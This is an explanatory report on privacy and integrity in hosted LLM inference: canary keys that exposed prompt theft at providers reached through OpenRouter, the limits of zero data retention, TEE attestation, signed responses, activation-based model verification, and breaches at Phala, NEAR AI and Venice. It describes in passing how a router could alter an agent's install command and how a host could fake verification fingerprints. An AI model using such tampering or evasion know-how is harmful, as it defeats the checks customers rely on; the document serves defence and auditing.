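By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed, according to anoni.net. Dragos's study describes three breached providers, but neither company says they are the same three. OpenRouter could equally have removed a provider for forwarding requests or ignoring privacy settings.

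The public notices don't identify the removed providers either. OpenRouter's announcement links to statements by Novita, Together and Phala, a host that sells hardware-protected inference. *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* (杨, 2026) adds Atlas Cloud to the companies that had published an account by 23 November. Any of these companies may still be on the platform, and a removed provider may have published nothing.

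OpenRouter says the findings "did not show any breach or unauthorized access of OpenRouter". Dragos's results are consistent with this, because the evidence in the largest breach points to the entrance of one provider's systems, and a thief inside OpenRouter would probably have collected secrets bound for many providers. But OpenRouter's statement covers only what the findings showed, and canaries can't prove that a company has no intruder.

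### What zero data retention did and did not prevent

Some of the secrets that attackers stole came from requests marked ZDR (zero data retention). Moore commented that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". Under ZDR, the provider promises not to store a prompt after processing it, but it still has to hold the text in readable form during processing, so an attacker can copy requests as they arrive.

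A promise of zero data retention (ZDR) would have helped more against a leak like Together's, where an outsider took prompts from an archive, because nobody can download a prompt months later if the provider never stored it. ZDR reduces how much text a single mistake can expose, provided that every system at the provider follows it.

If someone first uses a planted credential days after it was sent in a prompt, it must have been stored somewhere in the meantime, so the delay can show that a promise not to retain prompts was broken.

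| Event in the Dragos study | Time after the prompt |
| --- | --- |
| A thief tests stolen AWS keys | Within hours in some cases |
| Links sent to MiniMax's models open | 40 to 130 hours |
| Someone posts a secret link in a workplace chat | 24 days |
| A large US provider's crawler is still visiting a link | More than two months |

The chat was on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes of the post, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have found the rest in a stored copy. The Hacker News concludes that this person was reading the full prompt, but a log containing only the link would have been enough. The group may well have been employees investigating Dragos's complaint, which could be a legitimate reason to look for the link.

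The American crawler is harder to classify. Dragos had sent the link once, to the provider's search endpoint, and a search service may reasonably open a link it receives. But the crawler kept returning for more than two months, which suggests that the link was on a list of pages to revisit. The same could happen to a private link that a developer puts in a search request.

Forwarding also weakens zero data retention (ZDR). When a developer sends the ZDR setting, OpenRouter selects an endpoint whose provider has promised not to retain data. If that provider forwards the request, the next company may not have made that promise, or may never receive the setting. The customer has no contract with either company.

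According to anoni.net, China's rules on generative AI forbid providers from unlawfully keeping records that could identify a user or passing a user's records to others. But the rules cover only services offered to the public within mainland China, so a European developer who reaches a Chinese lab through an American host probably can't rely on them.

### What an unused secret leaves open

The use of a canary is strong evidence that the prompt containing it was read, because the secret existed only in that prompt and nobody could plausibly have guessed it. The main alternative explanation is a leak from the researchers' own records, but that would have exposed secrets regardless of where they had been sent. In the Dragos study, the leaks clustered at particular providers, models and times, which makes this explanation unlikely. MiniMax also confirmed that its systems had opened links, and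 Together found planted credentials among its stolen samples.

A used link doesn't always mean that a person read the prompt, because a program may have extracted the link without anyone looking at the rest. Passwords typed by hand are better evidence of a human reader.

An unused canary is weak evidence that nobody read the prompt. If a company sends 1,000 planted keys through one host and nobody tries any of them, it can be 95% confident, assuming the cases are independent, that fewer than about 0.3% of its prompts had keys that someone both read and used. But it would still know almost nothing about how many prompts were read. A reader who copied all 1,000 prompts but tried each key with a probability of only 1 in 1,000 would have about a 37% chance of trying none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

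Some readers would never try the planted credentials. A company collecting prompts to train a model has no need to log in to anyone's AWS account, and neither does a competitor looking for business plans. The Dragos figures are also incomplete for the last weeks of the study, because secrets planted in November had little time to surface. The count of three breached providers is therefore a minimum, and the number of prompts that leaked undetected is unknown.

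Canaries also don't test which model answered. In the largest breach, some secrets leaked from requests that no model had processed at all.

Planted keys are harder to evade selectively than statistical audits, because a provider can't easily tell a planted key from a real one without trying it, which reveals the theft. The provider could still recognise the account that sends the tests, so it is better to plant keys in ordinary work traffic than to send them from a known research account.

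Dragos recommends that developers plant such keys themselves and treat any use of one as an incident. A team with three permitted hosts needs a different key for each and has to keep each conversation on one host, with failover off. Otherwise, when a key is used, the team will know that a prompt leaked but not where.

Dragos also advises developers to choose their upstream providers, check that privacy settings actually change where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces. It thinks buying directly from a first-tier provider exposes data to the fewest parties, though the provider may still suffer a breach or share data with others. Running a model on one's own machine avoids the outside companies. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists, NVIDIA's DGX Spark, costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks running models locally makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

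## Hardware attestation and signed responses as proof of what ran

A provider can pass an outside test, such as an audit or a planted key, and behave differently afterwards. Some providers therefore offer technical evidence about the machine that handles each prompt. This evidence depends on a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), hardware that isolates running code and data from the machine's operator. A model can process only decrypted text, so a TEE keeps that text in memory that the machine's operating system can't read.

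### How attestation works

*Attestation* is a hardware-signed statement of which code is running in a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how a model service can use it. A typical exchange has six steps:

1. The provider publishes the source code of its serving software and the hash of the finished program.
2. When the protected machine starts, it measures each component before running it, which means that it calculates the component's hash.
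3. Software inside the TEE creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the TEE.
4. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurements and the public key.
5. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurements with the published hashes.
6. If everything matches, the client encrypts the prompt to the public key. The TEE decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer to a key that belongs to the client.

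The machine combines its measurements in a register, and software can change the register only by this rule:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

If an attacker alters the operating system, every later value in the register changes. A program that starts afterwards can add to the register but can't restore the value that an unaltered system would have produced. The client should also send a fresh random number for the hardware to include in the signed document. Otherwise, somebody could answer with a document signed before the machine changed.

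The graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the computation are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover them too. In one design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the GPU decrypts the prompt itself. In another, a trusted execution environment on the main processor decrypts the prompt and encrypts it again for the GPU, so the client has to verify both. Their paper does not cover the connections between GPUs, which matter for any model too large to fit on one GPU.

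Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Llama 3 8B on an NVIDIA H100 with and without a TEE. With one request at a time, throughput fell by 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, it fell by less than 3%, though the first token took 79 milliseconds to arrive instead of 68. Commercial hosts serve many customers at once, so their slowdown would probably be closer to 3%. But these measurements are for a small model on a single GPU.

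### What a gateway in the middle can still do

If an agent reaches the protected machine through an aggregator, checks the attestation itself and encrypts the prompt before sending it, the aggregator passes on text it can't read.

| Outcome | Effect of attestation | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another model answers | The aggregator can't use another machine, because no other machine has the private key | The provider can load different weights, unless the measurement covers them |
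| The named model answers on an unexpected host | None by itself | The document identifies hardware and code, not the company or the country |
| An intermediary alters the answer | The client detects the change | The client's own key must reach the TEE inside the encrypted part of the request |
| An unexpected party reads the prompt | Nobody outside the TEE can read it | Faulty code inside the TEE can still leak it, and published code can openly forward it |

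An unexpected host matters less if it can't read anything, although a customer with legal duties about where data goes would want to know which host was used. The aggregator still sees which account sent the request, when it was sent, and the request's approximate length.

The encryption also disables much of what gateways do. An aggregator that can't read a prompt can't compress it, convert it to another format or reuse a cached answer. Fallback becomes harder because the second host has a different key. The aggregator has to return the failure to the agent, which checks the second machine and encrypts the prompt again. This may be an advantage for a team worried about silent fallbacks.

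None of this applies if the agent uses the aggregator's ordinary interface. The aggregator then receives readable text, and only it can check the host's attestation before sending the prompt on. The developer has to trust the aggregator's claim that a TEE handled the request.

### What the machine must measure to prove which weights ran

A measurement of the serving software doesn't identify the model. The weights of a large model can be hundreds of gigabytes, and the software usually loads them from storage after it starts. If the software accepts any file the operator supplies, attestation may prove that a genuine copy of vLLM was running even though the operator had given it a much smaller model. Cai and colleagues say that proof requires verifiable measurements of both the software and the weights, and a way to distribute or check the models' hashes.

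One solution is to put the hash of the expected weights into the published code and have the code exit at startup if the weights file doesn't match. A client that has verified the code can then tell which weights the code accepted. For an open-weight model such as Kimi, anyone can download the official file and check that its hash matches.

The measurement should also cover the settings that affect the output, including numerical precision, the chat template and any system prompt the host adds. Otherwise, a host could run the right weights and still produce some of the poor results that benchmarks have found. The code must also prevent changes after startup. The inference engine SGLang can update the weights of a running server through an administrative function, and a measurement taken at startup would not record the update.

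Proprietary models are harder to verify because outsiders can't inspect the file. A matching hash shows that the machine loaded a file the developer approved, but the customer still relies on the developer to say which model is in it.

Developers also have a reason to want attestation, since it can stop a hosting company from copying their weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a scheme in which the developer encrypts and signs the weights, which remain unusable until they reach a machine that has passed attestation. Red Hat calls for mutual attestation, in which the model's owner and the user can each verify the machine before trusting it.

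### Signed responses

A simpler proposal needs no special hardware. The provider signs each response with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the public key that the provider has published. The signature covers four things:

signature = Sign(private key; hash(request), hash(response), model name, time)

The request has to be included because a router could otherwise return a genuine, signed answer to a different question.

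Suppose the model writes a command that installs a package, and a router changes one letter of the package's name. The altered response no longer matches the signed hash, so the client can reject it before the agent runs anything. Because the client checks every response, this works even if the router alters nothing until its 500th request or attacks only Rust projects. Screening tool calls on the user's machine can only show whether a command looks dangerous, not whether the router changed it.

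A signature can also expose a reseller that substitutes a different model. If the client expects OpenAI's signature on answers from GPT-5, the reseller can't produce one for text that a small open-weight model wrote. If the reseller asks OpenAI for a cheaper model instead, the signed model name won't be GPT-5.

A host can run a small model and sign the response with the name of a large one, deliberately or by mistake, and the signature will still be valid. The responses to requests that Anthropic misrouted in 2025 would presumably have carried valid signatures, since the routing fault didn't affect the model's name. A signature also doesn't show who read the prompt. A host can forward the prompt to another company and sign the result as if it had run the model itself.

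Routers often rewrite requests as part of their normal service, so the provider would sign a different request from the one the agent sent. The router would have to return a copy of the request it forwarded, and the client would have to decide whether the changes were acceptable. Agents also often receive answers a few words at a time, and they would have to wait for the signature at the end before running a tool call.

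These obstacles look manageable, and signing responses is much cheaper than replacing hardware, but as of April 2026 Liu and colleagues had found no provider that did it.

Signatures would also help settle disputes. If a later test shows that the named model couldn't have written a signed answer, the provider can't claim that a router changed the answer.

### Recomputing part of the inference

If the host cooperates, a test of which model ran can be far more precise than an audit of text alone. TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues published in 2025, uses a model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. The host sends the answer with a compact fingerprint of the largest activations from the model's last layer. Someone with the same weights can then run the model over the finished text and compare its activations with the fingerprint.

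The comparison allows for small numerical differences, because different GPUs don't give identical results. It is also faster than generating the answer, because the model can process a finished text all at once instead of producing it word by word.

Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected changes to the model, the prompt and the numerical precision with no false positives or false negatives in their tests. Each fingerprint covers 32 tokens and takes 258 bytes, so a 10,000-token answer needs about 81 kilobytes. Storing all the activations for just 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes, because Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at the fingerprinted layer, at two bytes each.

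*DiFR*, also from 2025, includes a method that needs no fingerprint. A model chooses each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. If the host and the verifier use the same seed, the verifier can predict all but the few tokens that numerical noise changes. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues score how far the answer departs from the prediction.

With about 300 tokens of output, this method distinguished 4-bit copies from the original with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen altered run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second version, which compresses activations differently from TOPLOC, needed only two tokens. These results are much better than those of text-only audits, but 4-bit copies are also easier to detect than the 8-bit copies that most of the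 methods Cai and colleagues tested failed to detect.

The methods work well against partial substitution. If a host uses another model for 10% of requests and a customer recomputes 30 randomly chosen answers from its normal traffic, the chance of checking at least one substituted answer is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The host has to send each answer before anyone decides which ones to check, so it can't reserve the correct model for audited requests.

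A host could still cheat under TOPLOC by having a cheap model write the answer, then running the named model over the text once to produce a correct fingerprint. That would cost less than generating the answer with the named model. Cheating this way is harder under DiFR's seed method, because the named model would usually have produced different words with that seed.

Both methods require the model's weights, so customers can't use them on Claude or GPT models without help from the developer. Neither method keeps the prompt private. In principle, zero-knowledge proofs could show that a host ran a secret model correctly without revealing its weights, but Cai and colleagues say the overhead is substantial for large models.

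### Failures at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice

TEEs are the only one of these methods that companies already sell widely as a privacy feature. In November 2026, three of the sellers had security problems. Miller (2026) traces the causes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*.

Phala sells only TEE-based inference, but one of its servers was running in a developer bypass mode, so the TEE wasn't protecting the prompts on it. The intruder also had to get past systems outside the TEE, and did so through Phala's monitoring dashboard. Miller connects this breach with the Dragos study and says the TEE should have stopped it if Phala had used the TEE properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems, in which Phala's live traffic passed through software left in a development mode.

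The three providers that OpenRouter removed without naming were apparently Phala, Atlas Cloud and GMICloud, according to a post on X that Miller cites. Traffic figures support the claim about Phala. OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's business, and sent nothing after 11 November.

Phala had another incident in June, in its business renting out protected machines. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) says that a bug in the company's API let an attacker change other customers' machines. The attacker added a script that ran as the machines started, and Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) warns that the script may have read customers' secrets after the machines decrypted them. Phala has fixed the bug and reversed the changes. An attestation that a customer checked before the attack would not have described the altered machine.

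At NEAR AI, the fault was in software inside the TEE. SGLang's function for updating weights can execute data it receives as code, so operators should put it behind an administrator password. According to Miller, NEAR AI never set one. The only barrier was NEAR AI's proxy, and a flaw in it let an outside request through.

The intruder could then watch requests, including those in confidential mode. Miller puts the intrusion between 6 and 8 November. The intruder also reached systems outside the TEE and downloaded data from 18 agents on an older service and account details for about 100 users. NEAR AI said that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". The vulnerable code was the code NEAR AI had published, so a client that compared measurements would have found a match.

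Venice resells protected inference from other companies and advertises end-to-end encryption. Each request includes the key to which the TEE should encrypt its answer, but the security researcher KTibow found that the format Venice uses leaves this key outside the encrypted part. Venice's server rewrites that field on every request, so an insider or an intruder on its servers could substitute their own key and read the answer. KTibow adds that they could also recover earlier parts of the conversation, since a model can repeat them in an answer.

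Unlike the Phala and NEAR AI cases, the Venice case involves a design flaw and no reported theft. Even with a genuine TEE and a correct attestation, the client had no proof that the TEE was using the client's key.

### Whether users could have noticed

The causes in the three cases were a server in the wrong mode, vulnerable software and a key in the wrong part of a message. Nobody broke the chip's isolation or forged its signature, which is a fair defence of the hardware. Providers can fix these kinds of faults without waiting for new chips.

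Attestation doesn't show that the hardware is unbreakable. In 2025, an attack called WireTap extracted attestation keys from machines with SGX, an older Intel technology. Anyone with such a key can sign false attestations, and Phala wrote that "trust collapses" once this happens. Phala said the attack hadn't affected it and announced a move to Intel's newer TDX and NVIDIA's technology. Later that year, an attack called TEE.fail extracted keys from TDX machines as well. Both attacks required physical access to the server, which rules out remote attackers but not a dishonest operator. TEEs are supposed to protect against such an operator, so physical security and independent control of the building still matter.

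The defence also does little for a customer who chose Phala because a TEE would enforce its privacy policy, since the breached server gave them no such protection. A client that checked the attestation strictly might have refused to send prompts to a server in bypass mode, if the mode was visible in the measurements. But most of the traffic came through OpenRouter, whose customers send readable text and don't normally check the host's hardware themselves.

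Even experts who looked for such faults had trouble finding them. The company teemoon reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July, dozens in all. It noted in August that SGLang's control functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy separated them from the internet, but it missed the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. Four volunteer reviews of Venice since March, including one by Miller himself, covered the relevant code but missed the exposed key.

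Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software that all three services run on, and of no bug bounty that covers private inference providers. Publishing code makes an audit possible, but somebody still has to pay for one. An ordinary developer can run a program to compare hashes but can't judge whether the code behind a matching hash is safe.

However, teemoon and KTibow could find what they did only because these companies publish so much. An ordinary host may also have servers with missing passwords, but outsiders would have no code to examine. Miller says that TEE providers are overrepresented among those OpenRouter removed, since together they carry at most 0.5% of its tokens. One company out of three is too little evidence to conclude that TEE providers are less secure than other hosts.

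For now, a client should probably treat attestation as a way to trust fewer parties. If the client checks it for every session, rejects debug modes and sends its own key inside the encryption, the operator's staff and the aggregator can no longer simply read the text. The client still has to trust the chip maker, the people who wrote and reviewed the serving software, and whoever guards the data center.

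### Confidential inference at the large laboratories

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta already run systems of this kind, but that users must still trust chip makers, network operators and abuse monitoring. Cohere added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September 2026. It plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026).

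OpenAI is testing a version for its own models, called Private Inference. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November 2026 that a small group of customers had begun to try it. The service keeps prompts and responses encrypted outside attested hardware so that OpenAI can't read them (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). It is in alpha and has no published price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a Chinese news report.

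OpenAI also has to detect misuse in text that its staff can't see. Its existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention judge each request separately, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that some serious risks appear only across several interactions. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for these risks automatically. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) says the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI now offers Private Safety Processing and Private Inference as the two parts of a package called Private Intelligence.

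How much a customer can verify will depend on what OpenAI publishes. A signed measurement is useful only if the customer can compare it with public code or the report of an auditor who has seen the code. Even then, the weights will presumably remain secret, so the customer will have to rely on OpenAI to say which model a hash belongs to. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this technology, lists software updates, incidents and users' appeals among the unresolved problems. Each update changes the measurement, so a client that accepts every new hash automatically again relies on the publisher, while one that waits for a review may lose access for days.

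In August, business customers had to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, Axios reported. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which the data stays in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated monitoring sends warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the text. Anthropic doesn't charge for the programme and planned to make it fully available later in the autumn, 凤凰网 reported.

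These safeguards control where the records are stored and who can open them. They don't by themselves isolate a prompt while Claude is processing it, which is when intruders copied text at several hosts in 2026. Anthropic's work on that problem includes the 2025 paper with Pattern Labs, which is a reference design rather than a service customers can buy. The paper is as much about preventing theft of weights as about protecting prompts. For the most dangerous models, it cites the research organisation RAND's recommendation that the weights be encrypted under a key held inside the TEE, and that the TEE itself resist physical attacks.
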